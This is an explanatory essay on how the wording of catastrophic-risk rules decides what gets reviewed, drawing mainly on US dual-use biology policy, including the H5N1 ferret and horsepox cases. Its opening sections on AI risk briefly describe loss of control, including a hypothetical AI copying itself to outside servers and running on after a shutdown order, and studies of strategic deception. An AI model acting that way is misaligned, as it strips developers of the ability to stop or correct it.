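# How the official definition of catastrophic risk shapes which AI safety work happens

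## How a definition of risk decides what gets examined

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives the examples of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Governments try to lower such risks partly through rules on research and technology. US agencies have given certain pathogen experiments extra scrutiny since 2012, and California and the European Union now have rules for companies that develop the most capable AI models.

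Every rule of this kind needs wording that lets scientists, companies and officials determine which cases it covers. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, calls that wording the trigger. Projects that meet the trigger get a closer look, while all others go ahead under ordinary procedures, however dangerous they may be.

Science alone does not settle how broadly to define a risk. The National Academies, which advise the US government, give the example of an agency worried about pollution from chlorine compounds. The agency can assess a narrow class such as dioxins, or it can treat thousands of organochlorines as a single hazard. Toxicology should inform that choice, but it remains a judgement, and the chemical industry has a large stake in the outcome.

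### The basic terms

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) point out in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* that "dual use" has two meanings. In export control, it describes items with both civilian and military applications. In the life sciences, dual-use research is legitimate research whose results could also do harm. For example, two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to learn which mutations let it spread between mammals, and their findings might also have helped someone build a weapon.

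The term "dual use" can cover almost anything if read loosely. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of a kitchen knife, and suggest requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. US advisers narrowed the term differently, with a category called dual-use research of concern (DURC). It covers research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could *directly* misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. Grinbaum and Adomaitis proposed extending this category to large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots.

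Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or enhanced property. Most of it is harmless. *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments* (Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale, 2023) gives the example of synthetic insulin, which exists because scientists gave cells the ability to make it. The bird flu experiments were also gain-of-function research, and in public debate the term came to mean work like that. *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum and colleagues, 2023) defended gain-of-function methods with examples such as vaccines, cancer-killing viruses and drought-resistant crops. A published reply, *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, dismissed the vaccine example as a red herring because nobody had ever feared "a Johnson & Johnson pandemic". The two papers do disagree about the worth of the bird flu work, but the rest of their dispute came from using one name for two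 very different sets of experiments.

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, and by what steps. In one example, an AI model with expert knowledge of pathogens helps a malicious user make and release one, causing mass illness and death. Chin prefers the term "risk pathways" because "threat" suggests a hostile person, and some AI risks don't involve one. Anyone who starts by asking who the attacker is will have trouble identifying those risks.

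That difference separates the two kinds of AI risk that matter most for what follows. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose using an AI system or a research result, as when a criminal group has a language model write malicious software. Loss of control means an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer and user in ways they cannot readily stop or correct, as it would if it copied itself to outside servers and kept running after its developer ordered a shutdown.

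Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and they also define it differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The EU's code of practice for AI developers, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An AI system that ignored instructions for an afternoon, until engineers cut off its access, would seem to fit the EU's definition but not the report's. California's law SB 53 also names loss of control, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which found no common and clear definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries.

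### From the wording to the next rule

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes in more detail than most rules what happens after officials write a trigger.

Under this policy, the scientist in charge must decide whether a proposed experiment meets the definition before anyone has done it, and must state the answer in writing before applying for federal money. Some researchers objected to similar wording in earlier policies, arguing that no one can know a pathogen's properties before making it. Epstein replies that it makes no sense to finish a project to learn whether it should have begun.

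An earlier US policy covered enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, meaning pathogens that researchers have made more transmissible or virulent until they could cause a pandemic. The US health department reviewed four proposals under it in about seven years. Yet when Gillum and colleagues surveyed biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might generate such pathogens, though several of the 63 may have worked at the same institution. Epstein compares the two figures and finds neither possible explanation reassuring: either the respondents thought the category was far wider than it was, or most of the relevant research never reached the reviewers.

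If the scientist answers that the 2026 definition may apply, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps weigh the risks against the benefits. If the proposal is in line for funding, a single independent body then reviews the full assessment and sends the agency a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable. If the scientist answers "no", the project skips both reviews unless the funding agency disagrees or an audit finds that the answer was wrong. The independent body may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year.

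The definition also affects where money and staff time go. The agency considers the recommendation when it decides on the grant. Institutions must appoint a contact officer, set up the committee and train their researchers every year, so staff spend time on the dangers that the trigger covers. AI regulators also have to divide their resources. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) advise them not to dismiss loss of control, but also not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence.

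Under the 2026 policy, funding agencies send the White House annual reports on the research that the independent body reviewed, along with any proposals for changing the process. The White House science office must revisit the policy at least every four years. Its staff will have much more documentation on projects that triggered a review than on projects that didn't.

Following the evidence can be similarly circular for AI. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". That rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. They caution that loss of control may look less well evidenced than comparably dangerous risks with simpler causes, and that responsible researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous properties under realistic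 conditions. A regulator who required equal evidence for every risk before naming it in a rule could wait a very long time, and meanwhile fewer people would have a duty to look for that evidence.

Accidents can also change a rule, even without evidence from records. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research after federal laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake and found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, although neither incident involved making a new pathogen.

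### The parts of a trigger

Two rules aimed at the same danger can differ in several ways, most visibly in what triggers them. A list-based definition names particular agents, experiments or weapons, while an outcome-based definition describes the dangerous result, whatever the starting material or method. In *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, Warmbrod, Montague and Gronvall (2021) argue that lists cover low-risk work on listed pathogens, miss risky work on unlisted ones, and go out of date.

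Defining the research by its method is no easier. Warmbrod and colleagues observe that if gain-of-function meant any work that puts a microbe under pressure to evolve, ordinary diagnostic laboratories would be doing it. If it meant only deliberate genetic engineering, one of the two bird flu experiments would not count, because that team introduced its mutations at random. Regulators of genetically modified crops face a similar choice between defining what they regulate by process or by product. *Plants Developed by New Genetic Modification Techniques*, a 2019 comparison of their systems, found that neither approach was better in general, and that the exact wording and how officials applied it mattered more.

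Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and a trigger has to set a bar for **how likely and how severe** the harm must be. In the 2026 US policy, research has the potential for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". Results that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. The policy attaches no number to the phrase, so a scientist who reads it as one chance in ten will flag far fewer projects than a colleague who reads it as one in a thousand. A separate bar for probability can also leave rare but enormous harms unexamined. One chance in 10,000 of killing ten million people means 1,000 expected deaths, but many readers would still call it highly unlikely.

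**Exemptions** remove cases that the wording would otherwise cover. An earlier US policy exempted disease surveillance and vaccine production, and Epstein welcomed the end of that exemption because a good purpose does not make a pathogen safe. The 2026 policy does not ban purely computational research, even when it is used to design new biological agents, unless the research involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern.

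The scientist who runs an experiment usually knows the most about it and also has the most to lose if it is judged to meet the definition of risk. US policies on enhanced pathogens have included a further review above the funding agency since 2013 to reduce real or apparent conflicts of interest, but this helps only with projects that somebody has already flagged.

Finally, what gets examined depends on **whom the rule reaches**. Epstein stresses that the US executive branch cannot regulate privately funded research unless a statute gives it the power. The 2026 policy still reaches some of this research, because it requires any institution that takes federal money for life sciences to check all its life-science research against the definitions, including work that others pay for. It strongly encourages companies that take no federal money to do the same, and warns that refusing may hurt their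 chances of federal funding later.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a country has 1,000 research projects, 20 of which could cause a catastrophe, and officials can choose a narrow or a broad trigger for review. In this example, all the figures are invented, and reviewers recognise every dangerous project they examine.

| | Narrow trigger | Broad trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous projects caught | 8 | 19 |
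| Harmless projects caught | 30 | 400 |
| Total reviews | 38 | 419 |
| Dangerous projects missed | 12 | 1 |
| Share of reviews that find real danger | about 21% | about 4.5% |

The broad trigger requires 381 more reviews than the narrow one and catches 11 more dangerous projects, or about 35 extra reviews for each. If a single missed project could start a pandemic, the extra reviews seem worthwhile. But the 400 harmless projects reviewed may include vaccine work that is now delayed, the sort of harm that worries Warmbrod and colleagues.

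The answer also depends on how many reviews the office can do. Suppose it can do 100 a year. Under the narrow trigger, it reviews all 38 projects and finds 8 dangerous ones. Under the broad trigger, 419 projects need review, and a random 100 of them will include only 4 or 5 dangerous ones on average. If the other 319 have to wait for review, the dangerous projects among them are held back, but the safe ones are delayed too. If they can go ahead unreviewed, the broad trigger protects people less well than the narrow one. With random selection, it protects people better only once the office can do about 177 reviews a year.

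The records would give a biased comparison of the two rules. Officials using the broad trigger would have 400 files on projects that turned out to be harmless, and could fairly complain of wasted effort. Officials using the narrow trigger would have 38 files, about one in five of them on a dangerous project, but none on the 12 dangerous projects they missed. To find those, someone would have to check the 962 projects that the narrow trigger left unexamined. A random audit of a quarter of them would find three of the 12 on average.

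## Rules that name pathogens and experiments

Starting in 2012, the first government-wide US rules on dual-use biology had federal agencies look only for projects that used one of 15 named pathogens or toxins and might produce one of seven named effects. Other projects could go ahead without a dual-use review. The list of effects came largely from an earlier proposal that didn't list any pathogens.

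### Seven experiments of concern

In 2001, Australian scientists inserted an immune-system gene into mousepox, a mouse virus related to smallpox. The altered virus killed 60% of vaccinated mice, as well as mice that were genetically resistant to ordinary mousepox. If the same change worked in a human virus, published research might show someone how to defeat a vaccine.

The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report, examined that experiment and two others. It proposed that experts review seven classes of experiment before anyone carried them out. The table compares these classes with the version that the US government later adopted.

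| Fink committee, 2004 | US policies, 2012 and 2014 |
|---|---|
| Show how to make a vaccine ineffective | Disrupt immunity or a vaccine's effect, without clinical or agricultural justification |
| Confer resistance to useful antibiotics or antivirals | Confer resistance to useful preventive measures or treatments |
| Evade diagnosis or detection | Help the agent evade detection (in the same class as resistance) |
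| Make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent | Enhance the agent's harmful consequences |
| Make a pathogen more transmissible | Increase the agent's stability, transmissibility or ability to disseminate |
| Alter a pathogen's host range | Alter the agent's host range, or the tissues it infects |
| Enable someone to make a weapon from an agent or toxin | No separate class, though stability and dissemination cover part of it |
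| No separate class | Make a host population more susceptible |
| No separate class | Recreate an eradicated or extinct agent from the list of 15 |

The committee offered its classes as illustrations. It limited them to microbes and to dangers it found plausible, and expected that others would have to broaden them. It also wanted the review to cover universities, government laboratories and businesses, regardless of who funded the work. About 400 institutional biosafety committees, most of them at institutions that had to review genetic engineering under federal guidelines, would review the experiments first.

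The study's committee at the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, doubted that a firm line could be drawn in advance between legitimate research and research that governments might justifiably prohibit. It wrote that the contrast could not be "stated in categorical terms". The seven classes were meant to prompt discussion among experts, and a project that matched one of them might still be well worth doing.

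On the committee's recommendation, the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to advise federal agencies on research that others could misuse. In 2007 the board defined dual use research of concern (DURC). According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the board wanted to emphasize that only a small set of experiments should raise significant concern.

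Two words narrow the definition most. The harm must come from results that others could "directly" misapply, which leaves out research that would help an attacker only after years of further work. Reviewers must also be able to "reasonably" anticipate such results from current understanding. The mousepox case shows how widely people can disagree about what was foreseeable. The Australian team called its result totally unexpected, while critics replied that earlier work had fully predicted it, as Godbold, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) recount in *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification*.

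The board also recommended a review process, but the government did not create one for another five years. By then, three large British funders had been checking grant applications for potential misuse since 2005.

### The dispute over bird flu in ferrets

In late 2011, US officials asked the board to review the papers that the laboratories had submitted to *Science* and *Nature* on the two H5N1 bird flu experiments. The altered viruses spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from birds. It did not pass from person to person, but the experiments suggested that mutations might allow it to.

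The laboratories had already done the research with money from the US health department, so the argument was mostly about publication. The board had no legal power over the journals, but in December it unanimously advised them to remove details that could help someone misuse the work. It also suggested a way to share the full methods with researchers who had a legitimate need for them. Some scientists agreed, and others wanted everything published.

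In January 2012, 39 researchers, including both papers' lead authors, agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In March the board considered revised manuscripts and changed its mind, voting to recommend full publication of both, one unanimously and the other by 12 to 6. The National Academies attribute the reversal partly to new information about the research and partly to the government's inability to make anyone withhold the deleted passages. A month after the votes, a new charter removed the board's task of giving guidance on particular experiments.

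As Epstein points out, the dispute also showed that the United States had no general policy on making such viruses or publishing the results.

### How the 2012 and 2014 policies worked

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) appeared on 29 March, shortly after the board's second vote. It moved the review from the publication stage to the funding stage and directed agencies to ask three questions in a fixed order.

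**Does the project use a listed agent?** The list had 15 entries:

- the viruses that cause highly pathogenic bird flu, Ebola, Marburg disease, foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest (a cattle plague), as well as the reconstructed 1918 flu virus and two forms of smallpox virus
- the bacteria that cause anthrax, plague, tularaemia, glanders and melioidosis
- botulinum toxin, and the bacteria that make it.

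All 15 were already subject to the select agent rules, which control who may hold dangerous pathogens. Officials picked them because they posed the greatest risk of *deliberate* misuse, with the potential for mass casualties or devastating effects on the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. The threat model was therefore someone who wanted a weapon. Laboratory accidents fell mainly under separate safety rules.

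The project had to produce, aim to produce, or be reasonably likely to produce one of the seven listed effects.

**Is it DURC?** Reviewers applied the general definition only to projects that met both earlier tests. The government had also made this definition stricter, replacing the board's "threat" with "significant threat with broad potential consequences". If a team altered the plague bacterium so that it infected a new species of laboratory animal, its host range would change, but reviewers might reasonably conclude that nobody could do much harm with the result.

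If the answer to all three questions was yes, the agency weighed the risks and benefits and drew up a plan with the researchers. It could ask them to change the experiment, add security, or test whether existing drugs worked against the new strain. If nothing reduced the risk enough, it could request voluntary cuts to publications, classify the work, or refuse to fund it. By 2017, no agency had reported using voluntary cuts, which had caused much trouble in the bird flu dispute.

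The *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use* (2014) gave universities and other research institutions a role in oversight from September 2015. Scientists using any listed agent had to refer the work to a committee of at least five people, with their own view of whether any of the seven effects applied. The committee made the final judgement. It had 30 days after its review to notify the government of any work that met the first two tests, even if it had decided the work was not DURC. If the work was DURC, the institution had 90 days to send the funding agency a draft plan for reducing the risk, and the agency had 60 days to approve one.

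The 2014 policy gave scientists less control over whether their work was reviewed than the 2026 policy, under which a scientist's "no" usually means there is no further review. In 2014 a scientist could argue that an anthrax experiment would have none of the seven effects, but the committee still reviewed the project because it used anthrax.

The policy also left out officially recognised weakened strains of the 15 agents, work with their genes alone, and computer modelling. When the White House asked whether to widen the scope, 11 of 18 comments favoured the proposed scope or a smaller one, and the other seven favoured a wider one. Eight of the 18 warned that a wider scope would harm research. One commenter suggested dropping the list of pathogens and reviewing all research that might have one of the seven effects, which is close to what the Fink committee had in mind.

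In the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), officials said they kept the list because many institutions had never done such reviews before, and promised to reconsider later. The comments are weak evidence that the narrow scope was right, since most came from the research institutions that would have had to do the extra work under a broader one.

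### Broader and shallower

Epstein finds that the 2012 policy would have covered the ferret experiments if it had existed when the scientists proposed them. Highly pathogenic bird flu was on its list of agents, and greater transmissibility was on its list of effects. This is a weak test of the policy, because officials issued it within weeks of a worldwide argument about those experiments and were very unlikely to leave them out.

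It is less clear what would have happened next. The agency would have assessed the risks and agreed a plan, and might then have funded the work. Epstein criticized the policy as both broader and shallower than the problem that prompted it. It covered many agents and effects that had nothing to do with making bird flu spread between people, but it held an experiment that might start a pandemic to no higher standard than one with far more limited consequences. For example, a project to make botulinum toxin more stable would have gone through the same process as one to make H5N1 airborne, even though the toxin, while extremely poisonous, cannot spread from one person to another.

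The breadth is easy to defend, since the Fink committee and the board had both wanted a general system. One could also answer the charge of shallowness by citing the policy's principle that safeguards should be "commensurate with the risk". But that principle left everything to the agency's discretion, and the policy didn't specify when an agency should refuse.

The health department set a stricter standard in February 2013, in a framework for funding H5N1 research. It applied only to experiments reasonably expected to enable flu viruses with the virulent form of a particular H5N1 gene to spread among mammals by respiratory droplets. Such a project needed approval from the department itself and had to meet seven conditions. Two of these were that the research question matter greatly to public health and that there be no feasible, less risky way to answer it.

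Epstein thinks the most important condition is that the virus could have evolved naturally. He calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus is very unlikely to arise in nature, people need little protection from it unless a laboratory makes it, so research on it creates most of the danger that the research is meant to guard against.

### How lists fall behind

The new framework was soon out of date. In early 2013, while the department was finishing and introducing it, Chinese health authorities reported deaths from a different bird flu, H7N9. Like H5N1, it did not spread easily between people, but scientists feared that it might mutate to do so. In April the US health secretary declared that H7N9 had significant potential to cause a public health emergency. The department extended the framework to H7N9 in August, six months after issuing it.

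Six months is fairly quick for a government, and the department could make the change itself. But the danger that worried officials was never specific to H5N1. They had described it by naming the virus in which they first saw it, and they realized the description was too narrow only after another outbreak.

The list of 15 had not changed since 2012 when Godbold and colleagues criticised it in 2023. It still included no coronavirus more than three years after COVID-19 appeared, although the 2017 framework for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which had no such list, could cover some coronavirus research. Mousepox was also missing, so a US agency applying the 2012 policy to the proposal for the Australian experiment would have stopped at the first question, even though Godbold and colleagues count three of the seven effects in that experiment.

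### The horsepox synthesis

The best-known case outside the list came in January 2018, when David Evans and colleagues published a method for building horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Scientists had considered horsepox extinct for decades. It belongs to the same genus as variola, the smallpox virus, which is officially held in only two laboratories. Evans had told the World Health Organization that the work was "a stark demonstration" that someone could make variola in the same way.

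Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, confirms that neither US nor Canadian dual-use oversight covered the work when the team did it. Three facts kept it outside the US policies:

- Horsepox was not among the 15 agents.
- The money came from Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a US company that received no federal funding for life-science research at the time.
- The laboratory was at the University of Alberta, and the 2014 policy applied to foreign institutions only if they received US funds for work on the listed agents.

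Koblentz calls the exemption for privately funded research a large and growing loophole, and warns that it could tempt scientists with risky projects to look for private backers. The loophole was a little smaller than that suggests, because only institutions that took no federal money for life sciences were exempt. If an American university took such money, the 2014 policy covered all its work on the 15 agents, including work that a company paid for.

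The horsepox experiment would have escaped review even if a laboratory in the United States had done it with a federal grant, because horsepox was not one of the 15 listed agents. The seventh effect, recreating an extinct agent, describes the experiment, but it applied only to agents on the list.

Dropping the list of pathogens might not have been enough either. Godbold and colleagues describe a Canadian rule that requires institutions to have a process for scientists to report research that could create a human pathogen with *increased* virulence, communicability or resistance to treatment. Evans's team was trying to recreate an old virus, not to make a worse one. The danger was that someone else could apply the team's method to smallpox.

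The general definition of DURC does cover methods, because it refers to knowledge and technologies that others could misapply. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) accept that their work was DURC for this reason. The scientists and their critic therefore agreed that the work met the official definition. Under the US policies, though, reviewers applied that definition only after checking research against the two lists, and the first would have excluded horsepox.

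Noyce and Evans reject the suggestion that nobody oversaw their work. They obtained the approvals their institution required, told the World Health Organization about their interests and paid attention to strict safety rules. They also had lawyers review the relevant legislation and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. These were serious precautions, but Koblentz wanted independent experts from several fields to weigh the risks and benefits before the experiment, and the four agencies evaluated a paper about a virus that already existed.

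An earlier review could have considered the work's benefits and risks, both of which are disputed. Tonix hoped for a safer smallpox vaccine, but Koblentz argues that safer vaccines were already available and that there was little market for another. Noyce and Evans stress that the work takes advanced training and infrastructure that few people have, whereas *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026) describes the protocol as one that many molecular biologists could carry out. After the synthesis, the US government and companies that make DNA to order began to consider how to strengthen the screening of customers' orders. Such screening might stop a dangerous project that no funding agency sees.

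### Looking beyond the list

The 2014 policy acknowledged that research outside its two lists might also be DURC, and it left institutions free to review that research. But federal oversight did not extend to these additional reviews, so an institution that found something worrying had no duty under the policy to report it or to agree on a plan with anyone.

Many institutions seem to have reviewed some experiments that the DURC policy did not cover. Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, asked US biosafety and biosecurity staff whether their workplaces did this. About 52% of academic respondents said yes, compared with 40% in government and 28% in commercial companies.

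As with this survey's figures on enhanced pathogens, the percentages count individual respondents rather than institutions. The commercial group was small, and the researchers invited only people affiliated with a biosafety association or listed as contacts for institutional biosafety committees, whose workplaces may be more careful than most. A "yes" could also mean anything from a thorough review of every project to an occasional conversation. If the pattern is right, voluntary review was less common in companies than in universities, and companies were also more likely to fall outside the federal rules.

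### What lists do well

People can easily tell whether a list covers their work. A laboratory manager can find out in minutes whether anyone is working with Ebola. The 2012 policy gave agencies 60 days to count all their current and proposed projects on the 15 agents, and 90 days to report how many were DURC. If the policy had instead covered every project that "might help a terrorist", agencies probably could not have finished the count in that time or reached comparable totals.

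Clarity helps mainly with the first question. The other two still require a forecast and a judgement. Godbold and colleagues note that US government auditors criticised the lack of any standard for what counts as "reasonably anticipated". When the White House consulted on the 2014 policy, four commenters objected to letting scientists assess the seven effects themselves, saying that the answer was subjective or that the scientists might lack the expertise. The list did limit these harder questions to a small number of projects.

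That should also have limited the burden on institutions. An institution with none of the 15 agents did not need a dual-use committee, and one with a single anthrax laboratory could concentrate on that laboratory. It is less certain how much burden a broader rule would have added. One institution told the White House that it already checked all its recombinant DNA work and all its high-containment research for dual-use risks, and that a wider federal scope would add no burden. Large institutions with established committees may find broader reviews much easier than small ones do.

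According to Godbold and colleagues, Britain's three largest life-science funders use the same list of experiments as the United States but apply it to all the research they are asked to fund, whatever the organism. So funders can administer a list of experiments without a list of pathogens. It is harder to say whether this catches more dangerous research. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014) observes that although such reviews had spread, there was little public explanation of how anyone conducted them.

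The US policies also seem to have made scientists more aware of the problem. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018), one participant thought that researchers and institutions were taking dual-use risks more seriously than they would have without the policy. Another reported that some institutions had started with the list and then screened a wider range of work. Scientists could also raise concerns about projects that the policy did not cover, because there was now someone to ask.

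These were impressions from people involved in the system, and nobody at the workshop offered a measurement. The benefit also depended on having a committee. Participants pointed out that many universities did not work with any of the 15 agents, so a scientist there who planned an experiment like the mousepox one might have had no relevant review body to consult.

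## How threat lists moved research money

In the autumn of 2001, anthrax spores sent through the US mail infected 22 people and killed five. As part of the government's response, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which belongs to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), drew up a list of priority pathogens for a large new programme of biodefence grants. Congress also tightened the rules on select agents, the listed pathogens and toxins that are subject to special legal controls. The agents of anthrax, plague, smallpox and botulism were on both lists, so scientists who studied them could get grants more easily, but the controls made the money harder to spend.

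### Money for the listed pathogens

Civilian biodefence spending by seven federal departments and agencies rose from $414 million in fiscal year 2001 to an estimated $7.6 billion in 2005. Research funding grew faster. NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) puts the institute's biodefence budget at $42 million in 2001 and about $1.7 billion in 2005, when it was well over a third of the institute's total spending. Biodefence research grants rose from 95 to an estimated 887.

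Expert panels began meeting in February 2002 to plan how to spend the money. Category A of the resulting list held the agents NIAID considered the gravest threats, such as those that cause smallpox and anthrax. Categories B and C held pathogens that were harder to deploy or less likely to do widespread harm. By 2005 the list had more than 50 organisms, including influenza, *Salmonella* and drug-resistant tuberculosis, which make many people ill even without a bioterrorist attack.

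Many microbiologists thought the programme was damaging their field. In March 2005, *An Open Letter to Elias Zerhouni* (Altman, Bassler and colleagues, 2005), published in *Science*, told the NIH's director that the programme had caused a crisis by moving funds from projects that mattered to public health to ones that mattered mainly to biodefence. More than 750 people who reviewed or received NIH grants signed the letter. Its organisers had counted NIAID grants in two periods. The last column below adjusts their figures because the second period was eight months shorter.

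| Subject of grant | Fiscal years 1996–2000 | Fiscal year 2001 to January 2005 | Change in total | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | down 27% | down 16% |
| Model microbes used in basic research | 490 | 289 | down 41% | down 32% |

NIAID replied within two weeks. It objected to the unequal periods, which do exaggerate the decline, but much of the decline remains after correcting for them. Its other objections are harder to check from the published numbers.

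One objection was that the organisers had looked at only four of the panels that review applications. The number of panels handling bacterial physiology had grown from 21 to 30 between 2000 and 2004, so some of the missing grants might have gone through other panels. NIAID counted the grants from all the panels and found that bacterial physiology was growing. But the growth came when the biodefence money arrived, and NIAID did not say how many of the new grants were for listed agents. A study of how the anthrax bacterium moves molecules across its membrane also counts as bacterial physiology. The total could therefore have risen while work on ordinary laboratory bacteria shrank, in which case both the organisers and NIAID were right.

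NIAID also pointed out that a search of grant summaries finds every project that mentions a disease, and that more summaries mentioned plague than described research on the plague bacterium. That would inflate the figure of 497. But if applicants became more eager to mention plague after 2001, that suggests they thought funding was available for it.

The number of non-biodefence research grants at the institute rose from 3,242 in 2001 to 3,478 in 2003, then fell to an estimated 3,280 in 2005. NIAID blamed the fall on a flattening budget and the rising cost of each grant. Spending on these grants grew throughout. The totals rule out a general collapse, but they cover everything from malaria to immunology and don't show what happened to the basic microbiology that worried the signatories.

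The dispute was partly about what counted as biodefence. UCSF (2005) reported that signatories at the University of California, San Francisco, objected to money going to "a handful of bioweapons agents" at the expense of diseases such as tuberculosis. Tuberculosis was a poor example because NIAID's spending on it outside its own laboratories had roughly doubled since 2000. The increase was partly due to the drug-resistant form being on the priority list.

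The same reply contains what may be the best evidence that a place on the list attracted money, although NIAID offered it to show that nobody had lost out. Between 2000 and 2004, the institute's funding for outside research rose by 270% for *Salmonella*, 560% for *Shigella* and 617% for *Campylobacter*. All three cause food poisoning or dysentery, and biodefence funds paid for research on them. Funding grew more slowly for several diseases that NIAID cited to show its commitment to non-biodefence research: 40% for malaria, 49% for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, and 65% for sexually transmitted infections other than HIV. The comparison would be stronger if NIAID had given the starting sums, since a few extra grants can raise a small field's funding by 600%.

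None of this proves that the money was diverted. Anthony Fauci, then NIAID's director, argued that the government had decided to spend $1.5 billion a year on biodefence and would have given it to other departments if NIH had turned it down (California Healthline, *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*). He seems to have been right about the money, since NIAID's non-biodefence budget grew by about 52% between 2000 and 2005, almost exactly in line with the rest of NIH.

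Researchers are harder to add than funding, at least in the short run. A bacteriologist who starts working on plague has less time for their previous research, and training a replacement takes years. NIAID acknowledged that biodefence had given experienced researchers from other fields new opportunities, and regarded this as a normal part of science. In 2004, 25.9% of biodefence grant applications succeeded, compared with 23.5% of other applications. Biodefence grants were therefore no longer much easier to win, as one would expect if many applicants had already moved into the field for the funding.

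Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 of NIH's own scientists had joined the criticism and that Zerhouni had agreed to meet the organisers.

### The cost of working with a select agent

The select agent rules began with a fraud in 1995. Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and links to a white supremacist group, used a faked letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial supplier. It was not illegal for him to have the bacteria, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress ordered controls in 1996 (Morse, 2015, *Pathogen Security*). From 1997, anyone who sent or received one of 42 listed agents had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

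That trigger was the transfer of an agent, and its weakness became obvious after the anthrax letters. When the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the anthrax bacterium, the CDC's list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had kept its own cultures since before 1997 had never needed to register. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended the controls to possession and use. Laboratories now had to register their agents, secure them, and submit the names and fingerprints of everyone with access for a government security check. By the end of 2012, there were over 400 registered facilities and more than 13,000 approved people.

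In 2010, Dias and colleagues published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of how these laws had affected research. They compared papers on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus from before and after 2002, leaving out review articles and other papers that the rules would not have affected. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent.

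According to Morse, the number of papers per year rose markedly after the laws passed, even though the laws might have been expected to drive scientists away. More institutions took part, and new authors entered the field, although many did not stay. International collaboration fell for anthrax but not for Ebola. A later study of a narrower subject, *Bibliometric Analysis and Visualization Mapping of Anthrax Vaccine Publications*, also found a significant increase in papers after 2000 and suggested the anthrax letters as a possible cause.

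The more worrying result was how much each paper cost.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues concluded that select agent research had become two to five times as expensive, but acknowledged that their data were uncertain. The *Klebsiella* row shows that papers were becoming more expensive anyway. If the same trend affected all three organisms, dividing by the *Klebsiella* increase leaves anthrax papers about 3.7 times as expensive as before and Ebola papers about 1.5 times.

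Even the smaller figures cannot be read as the cost of the rules. Morse, who worked at the CDC and helped design the original rules, points out that the study did not account for the type of research being done. It also did not account for the cost of laboratory animals and high-containment animal work, or for universities' growing use of grants to pay salaries.

A bigger problem is that the new money and the new rules arrived almost together. A field that suddenly receives many times its old budget will probably publish less per dollar for a while, even without new rules, because laboratories take time to equip and staff. NIAID was also pressing its biodefence researchers to develop products, and a dollar spent on testing a vaccine may produce fewer papers than one spent on basic biology. *Klebsiella* had neither the rules nor the biodefence boom, so comparing it with anthrax cannot separate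 the effect of the rules from that of the money. *Salmonella* would have made a useful second comparison because it was on NIAID's priority list but was not a select agent. If its papers had become nearly as expensive as those on anthrax, the laws would seem a much less likely cause.

The difference between anthrax and Ebola is also hard to explain. Both came under the same laws, yet the cost per paper rose far more for anthrax. Anthrax laboratories may have been less secure and had more to change, or anthrax may have received more of the money.

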